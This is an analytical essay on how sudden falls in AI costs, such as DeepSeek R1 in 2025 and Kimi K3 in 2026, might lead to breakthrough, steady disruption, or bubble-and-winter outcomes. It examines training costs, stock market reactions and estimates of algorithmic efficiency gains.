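# Breakthrough, steady disruption, or bubble and winter: where AI goes after a sudden fall in its cost

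## What are the three paths, and why does cheaper AI raise the question?

General-purpose AI models learn patterns from large collections of text, images and other data, and use them to answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks on a computer. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. They have needed very large sums of money, and the companies that build them expect to need more. Occasionally, though, a model nearly matches others that cost far more. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot released such models, R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Each time, investors asked whether the boom in AI spending was based on a mistake.

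An efficiency shock occurs when a capable but much cheaper model suddenly appears and many people revise at once what they think AI should cost. Before R1, the common view, as Fortune (2025) put it, was that AI would need "armies of engineers and war chests of chips". Then DeepSeek reported training a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million, which RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) said challenged assumptions about what frontier models require. Because the shock is to beliefs, it can happen even if costs have been falling on trend all along. Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this was the case with DeepSeek, though he heads Anthropic, a leading US developer, and so has a stake in the answer.

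When the cost of AI has fallen suddenly, people have predicted three different paths. On the steady disruption path, capabilities keep improving at about their recent rate while cheaper followers take business and profit from the leaders. On the breakthrough path, capabilities improve much faster than their recent trend. On the bubble-and-winter path, investment collapses and technical progress slows or stops for lack of money.

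### Where the money goes

Training builds a model by exposing it to billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

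Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Each request incurs this cost, which has grown since developers taught models to work through intermediate steps before answering. Training and inference both use compute, a term for either the computing work or the chips that do it.

Customers often pay by the token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. A model may read "unbelievable" as "un", "believe" and "able", according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The difference between what a developer earns on a token and what the token costs to produce has to pay for everything else, including training the next model.

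Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can download the models, run them and sell tokens. A hosting company that does this has no training costs to recover, so it can charge close to what it costs to run the model. Customers can use a closed model only through its owner's service or an approved reseller, and the owner has to charge for both training and running it.

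Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and the chips inside them. Cloud companies do most of this spending, rather than specialist AI developers. Tully (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic spent only $482 million on such assets in the first half of 2026, because it has mostly rented its compute. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta above $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, with guidance of $720–740 billion for the full year.

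Renting compute is still expensive. Compute and infrastructure took $18.8 billion of Anthropic's $34.5 billion in operating expenses over the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile (2026), in *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Contracts worth a further $69.8 billion, nearly all for compute, fall due in the twelve months after September. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was just under $17 billion. Four such quarters would bring in about $68 billion, all of which would go to the compute contracts, so the company needs growth to pay for anything else.

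### How one saving can lead in three directions

Developers speak of scaling laws, the regularity that more spending on training gives smoothly better results. Amodei illustrates it with round numbers: a $1 million model might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. As a formula, these numbers come to

score (%) = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(m × C)

where C is the training cost in millions of dollars and m is an efficiency multiplier, equal to 1 at the start.

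Suppose someone finds a method that doubles m. A developer can now reach 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million, or spend the same $10 million and reach about 46%. A follower will probably build the cheaper model and sell it at a lower price, while a leader has reason to build the better one. An investor who notices only the cheaper model may conclude that the industry has ordered twice as many chips as it needs. Amodei thinks companies put the whole saving into smarter models, and then spend more, because greater intelligence is worth so much.

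Reinvestment of this kind is not yet a breakthrough. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. In the formula, at constant spending, that adds a steady 12 points a year. Real scores are less regular, but the same reasoning applies. For progress to speed up and stay fast, m has to grow at an increasing rate, which requires an unusually large new method or AI that does the research itself.

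### The causal chains

Steady disruption starts when followers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such outputs. Customers soon have a cheaper substitute, and leading developers have to cut prices. Their margins shrink because their costs do not fall to match: 70% by value of the infrastructure contracts that Tully examined are non-cancellable. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that differentiation among advanced models "may narrow", as reported in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

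Capability meanwhile keeps rising at the old rate, because distillation needs a stronger model to copy and somebody still has to build it. This looks like the path's weakest assumption, because if copying takes the leaders' profits, it also takes the money they need to build the next model. The path holds only as long as leaders earn enough, or investors trust them enough, to keep building stronger models.

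On the breakthrough path, the leaders adopt the cheaper method and put the saving into larger training runs, or into AI systems that write code, run experiments and look for better methods. Better methods raise m, and a higher m makes the AI systems better at research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this loop as the core of Anthropic's business plan. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's warning that full "recursive self-improvement" has not yet arrived but could come before people are ready for it. The loop breaks down if research runs short of something cheaper AI does not supply, such as chips for experiments, or if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

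The bubble-and-winter path depends on what investors believe. It begins with an inference that Amar Bhide (2025) drew soon after R1, that if DeepSeek's claims were true, demand for high-end chips would be lower than anticipated. On this path, cloud companies then cancel data centres and lenders withdraw. Developers that depend on outside funding can no longer pay for large training runs, research teams shrink, and progress slows or stops for years, a period known as an AI winter.

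The blog Soft Machines, in *The economic impact of AI*, describes another route to the crash, in which rival models, many of them open, destroy the leaders' pricing power and data centre owners write off their facilities. This is a more extreme form of steady disruption, so a year of thin margins would fit either path. The spending now depends on investors' patience. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. But a market scare need not lead to a winter. Siegler (2026), in *DeepSought*, found that the expected winter had not come a year after R1.

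### Definitions that could fail

If these accounts are stated loosely, almost any news can fit each of them. Numerical thresholds make them testable by December 2028. Those below are conventions, and somewhat different ones would be just as defensible.

A convenient measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/d) in two years. As an illustration, it would grow 16-fold if d were 6, 256-fold if d were 3, and fourfold if d were 12. Outcomes that far apart should be easy to distinguish, provided that evaluators can still find tasks long enough to measure. The baseline should be the doubling time measured over 2026, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* bases its figure of about seven months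 on evidence from before December 2025. The measure is also weighted toward software tasks, so it would miss a leap in robotics alone.

Anthropic is a useful gauge of the leading AI companies' finances because nearly all its revenue comes from AI. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out items such as pay in shares, fell from about 19% to about 15%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

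That fall is probably not disruption, though it looks like it. The company attributes the quarter's operating loss largely to $5 billion of compute that it secured through short-term commitments, at much higher prices than in its multi-year contracts. Paying extra for capacity is a different problem from losing customers, so a test for disruption has to include the followers' share of spending as well as the leaders' margins.

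Capital expenditure by the big cloud companies is a better measure of investment than share prices, which can fall sharply even when business is growing. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $500 billion of market value in one day in October 2026, just after it reported that cloud revenue had more than doubled, according to Chittum. A fall in capital expenditure to below half its 2026 level seems a fair threshold for a collapse. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $416 billion for 2025, $777 billion for 2026 and an expected $1.2 trillion for 2028. Half of the 2026 figure is slightly less than the companies spent in 2025 and about a third of what analysts expect for 2028. After R1, the consultancy Bain outlined a milder scenario in which spending on inference infrastructure would fall by 30% to 50%, cutting only $15 billion from each provider's annual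 budget of $80–100 billion.

| Path | Capability | Leaders' revenue and margins | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady disruption | Doubling time stays between half and twice its 2026 value | Adjusted margins below 15% for a full year while followers' share of spending rises | At least half the 2026 level |
| Breakthrough | Doubling time below half its 2026 value for a full year | Revenue still growing, adjusted margins at 15% or more | At or above the 2026 level |
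| Bubble and winter | Doubling time above twice its 2026 value for a full year | Revenue lower than the year before | Below half the 2026 level |

A path is false if any entry in its row has not happened by December 2028. For the bubble-and-winter path, this test can detect only the start of a winter, because a winter lasts for years and a funding cut may take time to affect new models.

### Two variables and nine outcomes

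Under this rule, all three paths would be false if capabilities grew much faster while the leading companies went bankrupt, even though that would be a very large change. This is because each path combines two variables, the pace of capability growth and the state of finance. Capability growth can be faster, unchanged or stalled, where "stalled" includes a severe slowdown as well as a halt. The state of finance is a boom if investment stays at or above its 2026 level and the leading companies keep their margins, a collapse if investment falls below half that level, and a shake-out if it is anywhere in between.

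| Pace of capability | Boom | Shake-out | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | **Breakthrough path** | No name: AI leaps ahead, but rivals copy it so fast that users get the gains | No name: companies fail while AI-run research accelerates on existing chips |
| Unchanged | No name: cheaper AI finds enough new use to keep everyone growing | **Steady disruption path** | No name: investors lose their money and progress carries on |
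| Stalled | No name: models level off, but businesses still profit from adopting them | No name: followers catch up completely and models become a commodity | **Bubble-and-winter path** |

In all three paths, money and capability rise and fall together. There are good reasons to expect this much of the time, because money buys compute and better models bring in revenue. But neither link always holds. If competitors copy a better model, its developer may not profit from it. Chips also keep working after their owner goes bankrupt, and a buyer may get them at a low price.

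The technology publisher O'Reilly makes a related argument about railways and fibre-optic cable, where speculative excess left infrastructure that supported decades of growth. It doubts that AI chips will hold their value in the same way, because their useful life is short. If so, AI progress could continue on old hardware for a few years after a collapse, but then someone, perhaps in another country, would have to start buying chips again. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) raises the possibility that China would gain in the long term from an American crash. In that case, financial conditions in one country would be a poor guide to AI capability worldwide.

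The upper right of the table usually gets too little attention. In November 2026, AI shares fell steeply and AI proved famous open conjectures. A fall in share prices is far from a collapse in investment, but it shows that bad financial news and fast technical progress can come at the same time.

The combination of unchanged progress and a continuing boom is easy to overlook because nothing dramatic happens. For the boom to continue, AI use must grow at least as fast as prices fall. If the price of a token falls to a tenth, people must use at least ten times as many tokens. Economists call the extra use a rebound effect.

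Financial outcomes can also differ between kinds of company. Theodoros Evgeniou, a professor at the business school INSEAD, suggested in INSEAD Knowledge's *What Comes After DeepSeek?* that DeepSeek had effectively ended the corporate race to build models, and that wide adoption would now make demand for compute and energy surge. In that case, companies that sell models would go through a shake-out while those that own the chips would boom.

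## What happened when cheap, capable models appeared in January 2025 and July 2026?

DeepSeek, an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released a general-purpose model named V3 in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it had made by training V3 further to reason step by step. Both models contributed to the January shock. The famous cost figure was for V3, and R1 was the model priced below OpenAI's reasoning model.

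### How DeepSeek saved computing

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, on any one token. DeepSeek explained this design, called a mixture of experts, in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Most of the parameters sit in separate blocks called experts. A small component, the router, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. The amount of arithmetic depends on the parameters in use, so V3 needs about as much as a far smaller model. But the router may pick any of the experts for the next token, so the chips have to hold all of them in memory.

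Routers tend to overuse a few experts, which leaves the chips holding the others idle. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus. The router picks the experts with the highest score plus bonus, and after every training step the bonus goes down a little for overloaded experts and up for underused ones. The bonus affects which experts the router picks, but not how much their outputs count.

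DeepSeek also cut the memory that a model needs for text it has already read. An ordinary model keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token, and this cache grows as a conversation gets longer. V3 keeps one much shorter list, c, and rebuilds the other two from it:

c = W₁ × h, key = W₂ × c, value = W₃ × c

Here h is the model's internal representation of the token, and each W is a grid of numbers that the model learns in training. A short extra list records the token's position. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, put the reduction in the cache at about 93%. At that rate, about 15 conversations fit in the space that one took before.

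Finally, DeepSeek did much of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the space of the more common 16-bit ones. DeepSeek presented this as the first demonstration of the method on an extremely large model, but Patel and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that leading American developers had been doing it for some time. Both could be right, because American developers publish few such details.

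R1 added a cheap way to teach reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company described a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program gave each answer a reward r for being correct and properly laid out, and compared it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

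If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This method requires questions whose answers a program can check, but it doesn't require anyone to write out solutions for the model to copy.

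An experimental version trained only in this way, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek used several thousand example conversations and more rounds of training to make R1. R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer during training, because the model learned to check its work and try other approaches, so each answer took more computing to produce. This would matter for the argument about chips.

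### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek estimated V3's training cost at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections, made to comply with American export rules. Nearly all the hours went to the main stage of training, in which V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens.

Outsiders can check this. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations in a training run is six times the active parameters times the tokens, which here gives

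6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That total works out to about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip over the reported hours, well below an H800's peak. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, made the same calculation of total operations and called DeepSeek's figures "if anything high" for such a model.

The figure is therefore believable, but it covers only the final run. DeepSeek wrote that it left out earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes the cost of training a model in the R1 series whose outputs were used in V3's last stage. Patel and colleagues noted that the compressed cache alone had taken a team several months to develop. They estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion in total on servers, with another $944 million to operate them.

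DeepSeek at first gave no cost for R1 itself, and Patel and colleagues suspected that it was hiding a large amount of computing. A later version of the paper put the extra training at 147,000 chip hours, or $294,000, which is about 5% of the hours spent on V3. If that account is complete, the suspicion was wrong. However, the total again omits preparatory experiments, this time with a smaller model on older chips.

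The $6 million figure covers only the rent for the last, successful training run, and the $1.6 billion figure covers a stock of equipment that also served other research and High-Flyer's trading, so neither is the cost of R1. Comparing one training run with another is fairer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites Stanford estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. V3 was therefore 14 to 30 times cheaper to train, though some saving was to be expected from a newer model.

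Customers could see the saving in R1's price. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's o1-preview cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. They also noted that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking, a month earlier without causing the same excitement.

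### The fall in January 2025 and the weeks after it

Investors reacted a week after R1 came out and a month after DeepSeek published the cost of V3. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's store. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% that day. The company lost $593 billion of market value according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, or $589 billion according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). The loss was the largest in one day by any company until then, and more than double the previous record, which was also Nvidia's.

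Other chip designers did as badly, with Broadcom down 17.4% and Marvell down 19.1%. But some of the companies that buy the chips rose between 24 and 27 January, with Amazon up 0.2% and Meta up 1.9%, according to Taboga. This looks more like fear about chip sales than a loss of faith in AI, since cheaper training would help companies that spend heavily on it.

An investor who thought DeepSeek's papers justified the 17% fall in Nvidia's share price had to assume that other companies could match the savings and would then buy fewer chips instead of training better models. The papers are good evidence for the first assumption because they describe the methods in enough detail to copy, but they contain no evidence about how companies would respond to the savings.

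Nvidia disagreed with the investors who were selling its shares. It called R1 a perfect example of "Test Time Scaling", meaning that a model does better when it uses more computing on each answer. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, but the fact that R1-Zero's answers grew longer supports its claim.

The companies that buy the most chips soon announced their spending plans. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told analysts that investing "very heavily" in infrastructure would be an advantage over time, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft predicted "exponentially more demand" as AI became more efficient, according to Bizcommunity's *Microsoft, Meta CEOs defend AI spending after DeepSeek stuns tech world*. The Star (2025) reported that by 10 February Amazon was planning more than $100 billion of capital expenditure for the year, Microsoft more than $80 billion, Alphabet $75 billion and Meta up to $65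 billion, or about $320 billion in total. The same four companies had already raised their spending by 63% in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025).

Meta was only reaffirming an earlier plan. Alphabet's figure, however, was almost 30% higher than the market had expected, according to UBS's *CIO maintains a positive view on the investment case* (2025). In response, the bank raised its forecast for the four companies to $302 billion. Within two weeks, investors who had sold Nvidia because they expected its customers to cut back had fairly direct evidence that those customers would not do so in 2025.

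American technology shares soon began to rise again, after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments worth many billions, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), summarising a report in The Wall Street Journal. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. That growth rules out the collapse in chip sales that some investors who sold shares had feared, but it does not prove that cheaper models raised demand, which might have grown even faster without them.

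### TurboQuant and memory chips, March 2026

The next scare, a smaller one, came in March 2026, when shares in memory-chip makers fell after Google publicised TurboQuant, a method that cuts the memory needed to run models. TurboQuant compresses the same cache that DeepSeek had, but in a different way. DeepSeek shortened the stored lists of numbers, whereas TurboQuant rounds each number to fewer bits, with little harm to the model's answers. As with V3, the research was not new. Google's researchers had first posted it in April 2025.

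TurboQuant showed that a conversation of a given length can take up less memory. Investors inferred that the world would buy fewer memory chips, but this does not necessarily follow, because a data-centre operator can use the freed space to serve more customers at once or handle longer documents. The method also does not shrink a model's parameters, which were what made Kimi K3 so hard to host four months later.

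### Why Kimi K3 was a different kind of model

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (17 July in some reports). Many people called it a second DeepSeek moment. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews, reported that Moonshot promised performance near that of OpenAI and Anthropic "at a fraction of the cost", a description that fits DeepSeek's R1 much better than K3.

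| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion (5.5%) | 104 billion (3.7%) |
| Memory for the parameters alone | About 670 gigabytes | About 1,400 gigabytes |
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $0.55 and $2.19 | $3 and $15 |
| Price of a close American rival | $15 and $60 (o1-preview) | $5 and $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
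| Nvidia's shares | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |

The prices and share movements in the table come from Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, who measured the movements from 24 to 27 January 2025 and from 15 to 17 July 2026. The memory figures are the number of parameters multiplied by one byte for R1 and half a byte for K3.

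K3 is also a mixture of experts, even sparser than V3. Its router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, according to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). Because the whole model is so large, those experts and the parts that every token passes through still total 104 billion parameters, according to the *Kimi K3* model card. K3 therefore needs nearly three times as much arithmetic per token as R1.

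Its size also makes it awkward to host. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips with fast connections between them. The model uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so each expert processes one token in 56 on average. A host has to process many requests together, or most of the experts it pays to keep in memory will be little used. A large cloud company can manage this, but a small firm that wants a private copy would probably find it expensive.

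Moonshot did make efficiency gains. In the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), it credits new design and training methods with getting about 2.5 times as much from a given amount of computing as K2, its previous generation. Of the model's 93 layers, 24 use a version of DeepSeek's compressed cache, which shows how quickly a published method can spread. The other 69 keep a running summary of fixed size instead of a growing cache. But Moonshot used the gains to build the largest open-weight model yet, much as Amodei had said developers would.

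The result was a model close to the frontier. It ranked third on a broad index of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot itself wrote that K3 trailed those two overall and left a "noticeable gap in user experience". Some of K3's victories in individual tests need care. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, it scored 42 against Fable 5's 35, but the model card notes that Fable 5 ran into fallbacks on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. (Anthropic's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model.)

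The price fits this position. K3 cost about half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas R1 had cost about a twenty-seventh as much as o1-preview. K3's output tokens cost more than three times as much as those of the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.AI. The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* presented the price as a sign that Moonshot believed it could charge more than other Chinese developers. K3 also used many tokens, so its price advantage on a whole task was smaller than its price per token suggests.

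The K3 release therefore showed that a Chinese company could build an open-weight model near the frontier, at a scale no one had tried with open weights, but not that such a model was cheap to train. Taboga notes that the release included no training-cost claim like DeepSeek's $5.6 million, and it was unclear at the time which chips Moonshot had used.

### Why shares fell in July 2026

Many investors nevertheless drew the same conclusion as in January 2025. They worried that Chinese progress would reduce American companies' need to invest heavily in chips and data centres, according to Vedomosti's *Китайская модель Kimi K3 обрушила акции мировых ИИ-компаний* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. An index of Asian chipmakers fell by more than 6% on 17 July, and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, lost about 9%.

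The biggest losers, though, were K3's direct competitors in China. Between 15 and 17 July, Z.AI fell by 35.1% and MiniMax, another developer of open-weight models, by 17.1%. Taboga argues that K3 showed there was one more credible supplier at existing prices, and that this hurt companies with little to sell besides a model. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large businesses around them, lost only 0.7% and 1.3%.

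This explains the Chinese shares well, but the American ones less well. Alphabet fell by 6.5% and Meta by 5.2%, both more than Nvidia, even though each has a huge business around its models. Something else probably pushed those shares down.

Taboga lists several other possible causes: earnings season, a wider revaluation of chip shares that was already under way, and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Vedomosti mentions doubts about the returns on AI investment, high share valuations and investors' fatigue with AI. The Straits Times reports a concern that a long rally had gone too far. Taboga does not try to separate K3's effect from the rest, and warns that the other events could have hidden part of it as well as added to it.

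The chip index lost about 10% over the whole week, according to InternetUA, but only 5.8% between the close on Wednesday 15 July and the close on Friday. If both figures refer to the same index, it had already lost between 4% and 5% before Moonshot released K3. The week was also the Nasdaq 100's worst in only about a month, so falls of this size were not rare that summer. The fall in January 2025 is much easier to attribute to a new model, because one story dominated and the record loss was concentrated in the companies it concerned.

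### A shortage of chips to serve K3

Within days of the release, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its capacity. Lango (2026), in *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3*, argued from the shortage that the market had misjudged the release and that cheaper models may strengthen demand for infrastructure. TechNews' *中國 AI 模型嚇壞華爾街* (2026) reported a similar opinion from an analyst named Baker. Investors in other countries had sold chip shares on Friday in response to the release, but shares in Chinese chipmakers rose on Monday 20 July because investors expected competition between developers to increase spending on chips. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp. rose by as much as 5.4%.

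The shortage is good evidence that K3 needs a lot of hardware and that customers wanted it at $3 and $15, but weak evidence about chip demand worldwide. Moonshot was a fairly small company, with annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June, and American export rules restrict which chips it can buy, so it could have run short even if there were spare chips elsewhere. Some of the new subscribers may also have left other services, which would have freed the chips they had been using there.

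A few days after K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 and went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot had published K3's parameters under its own licence by 27 July, so companies with more chips could offer the model themselves.

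## How fast does AI get cheaper, and did these models beat the trend?

AI had been getting cheaper quickly for years before January 2025. A model that matches last year's best at a third of the cost may be typical for its date, so V3 and K3 have to be compared with the usual rate of decline in cost. Published estimates of that rate range from less than 2-fold to 900-fold a year, largely because researchers have measured different things.

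### Three kinds of cost

The basic method is to fix a level of performance, such as a score on a test, and ask how much compute a developer needs to reach it in successive years. If the requirement halves every h months, algorithmic efficiency grows each year by a factor of

2^(12/h)

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a halving time of 8.4 months, from a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The study's margin of error is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 6.3 to 1.8 a year.

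This rate is for training. Customers care more about the price of inference at a given level of performance, which also depends on the cost of chips and the seller's profit margin. The price of running the best available model can rise even as training costs and the price of inference at a fixed level of performance fall, because the best model's performance isn't fixed. This has happened in recent years.

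### The price of a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out what it cost to run whole tests. They took Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model had used on a test and multiplied them by the lowest price on offer at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. Pricing the whole test matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive to use. They then fitted a line of the form

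log(price of the test) = a + b × score + c × time

with the score on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The number c gives the yearly change in price for a given score. Their main results leave out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price, since a careful buyer would have no reason to choose it.

The price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. It fell 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, but that estimate is based on only 13 observations, and its margin of error includes the possibility that the price didn't fall.

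Part of the fall came from cheaper chips and thinner profits. To exclude the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which hosts should sell at close to cost. The yearly fall was then about 4.6-fold on both the science and the mathematics. The cost of a given amount of chip performance drops by about 30% a year, so dividing by 1/0.7, or 1.43, leaves a yearly fall of a little over 3-fold. They call this remainder algorithmic progress, in a broad sense that includes better training data and distillation.

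That figure describes the models that were the best value for money, though it is reassuringly close to the one for training. Models in general did much worse. Across all 72 observations of open-weight models on the science questions, the price of a given score did not clearly fall after adjusting for cheaper chips.

Meanwhile, running whichever model held the record became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the bill rises tenfold. About half of the progress on the science questions disappeared when Gundlach and colleagues held the price of the test constant.

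List prices show a similar split. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, while flagship prices followed no steady trend. Economy prices therefore fell only 1.9-fold a year. This is slower than the rates above because it tracks a class of product, and the economy models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2023.

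### Where 900 times a year comes from

The highest figure in circulation comes from a 2025 analysis by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI. They chose a test score that some notable model had reached, listed each later model that reached it at a new lowest price, and fitted a line through those prices. They repeated this for six tests and many scores, and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

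The 900-fold line is fitted to four models over seven months. GPT-4o scored 53% on GPQA Diamond in May 2024 at $7.50 per million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched it in June for $6.00, Gemini 1.5 Pro in September for $2.19, and Microsoft's small model Phi 4 in December for $0.12. The line falls about 53-fold in that time, and the figure of roughly 900-fold extrapolates that rate to a full year rather than reporting an observed drop.

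Phi 4 also strongly affects the result. Its developers trained it heavily on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. This can make a small model very good at exam questions without making it equally useful elsewhere. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Phi 4 scored below the 86% that GPT-4 reached in 2023.

*The Price of Progress* gives three reasons for its lower figures: it measures the price of running a whole test rather than the price per token, it has several times more models for each test, and it leaves out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The third reason is doubtful, because Epoch AI found the fastest falls after January 2024. Pricing by the token does not explain much either, since the largest gap that Cottier's group found between the two methods was 400-fold against 200-fold. The number of models is therefore the best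 explanation. A line fitted to four points can be very steep by chance, and chance is probably part of why the steepest of the 21 fitted lines is so steep.

The same problem affects estimates for training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier with less compute. It estimated that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but calls the method "quite unreliable".

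### Gains that appear only at scale

Even a well-measured rate doesn't show where the gain comes from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the progress from 2012 to 2023, which an earlier estimate had put at 22,000-fold, by adding up individual improvements. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same level.

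Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Together, they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for methods outside these experiments still left the total gain under a factor of 100.

Their explanation for the missing gain is that some methods help more as the training budget grows. If C is the compute used, the saving from a new method can be written as

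saving = k × C^s

An ordinary improvement has s = 0 and saves the same proportion at any size. If s were 0.3, each tenfold increase in the budget would double the saving. To test whether savings grow with size, they trained LSTMs and transformers, the design behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one.

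Extending the line to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical large budget in 2023, gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. Dividing compute better between larger models and more training text contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of nearly 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the gain, measured in logarithms.

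This is a long extrapolation. The study's largest model had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. The study also stops at 2023, before most of the work on reasoning. I trust the direction of the finding more than the 88% figure.

If the finding is right, the rate of "3 times a year" is partly a by-product of growing budgets and depends on the baseline. Successive transformers trained with more and more compute gain 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with an earlier transformer.

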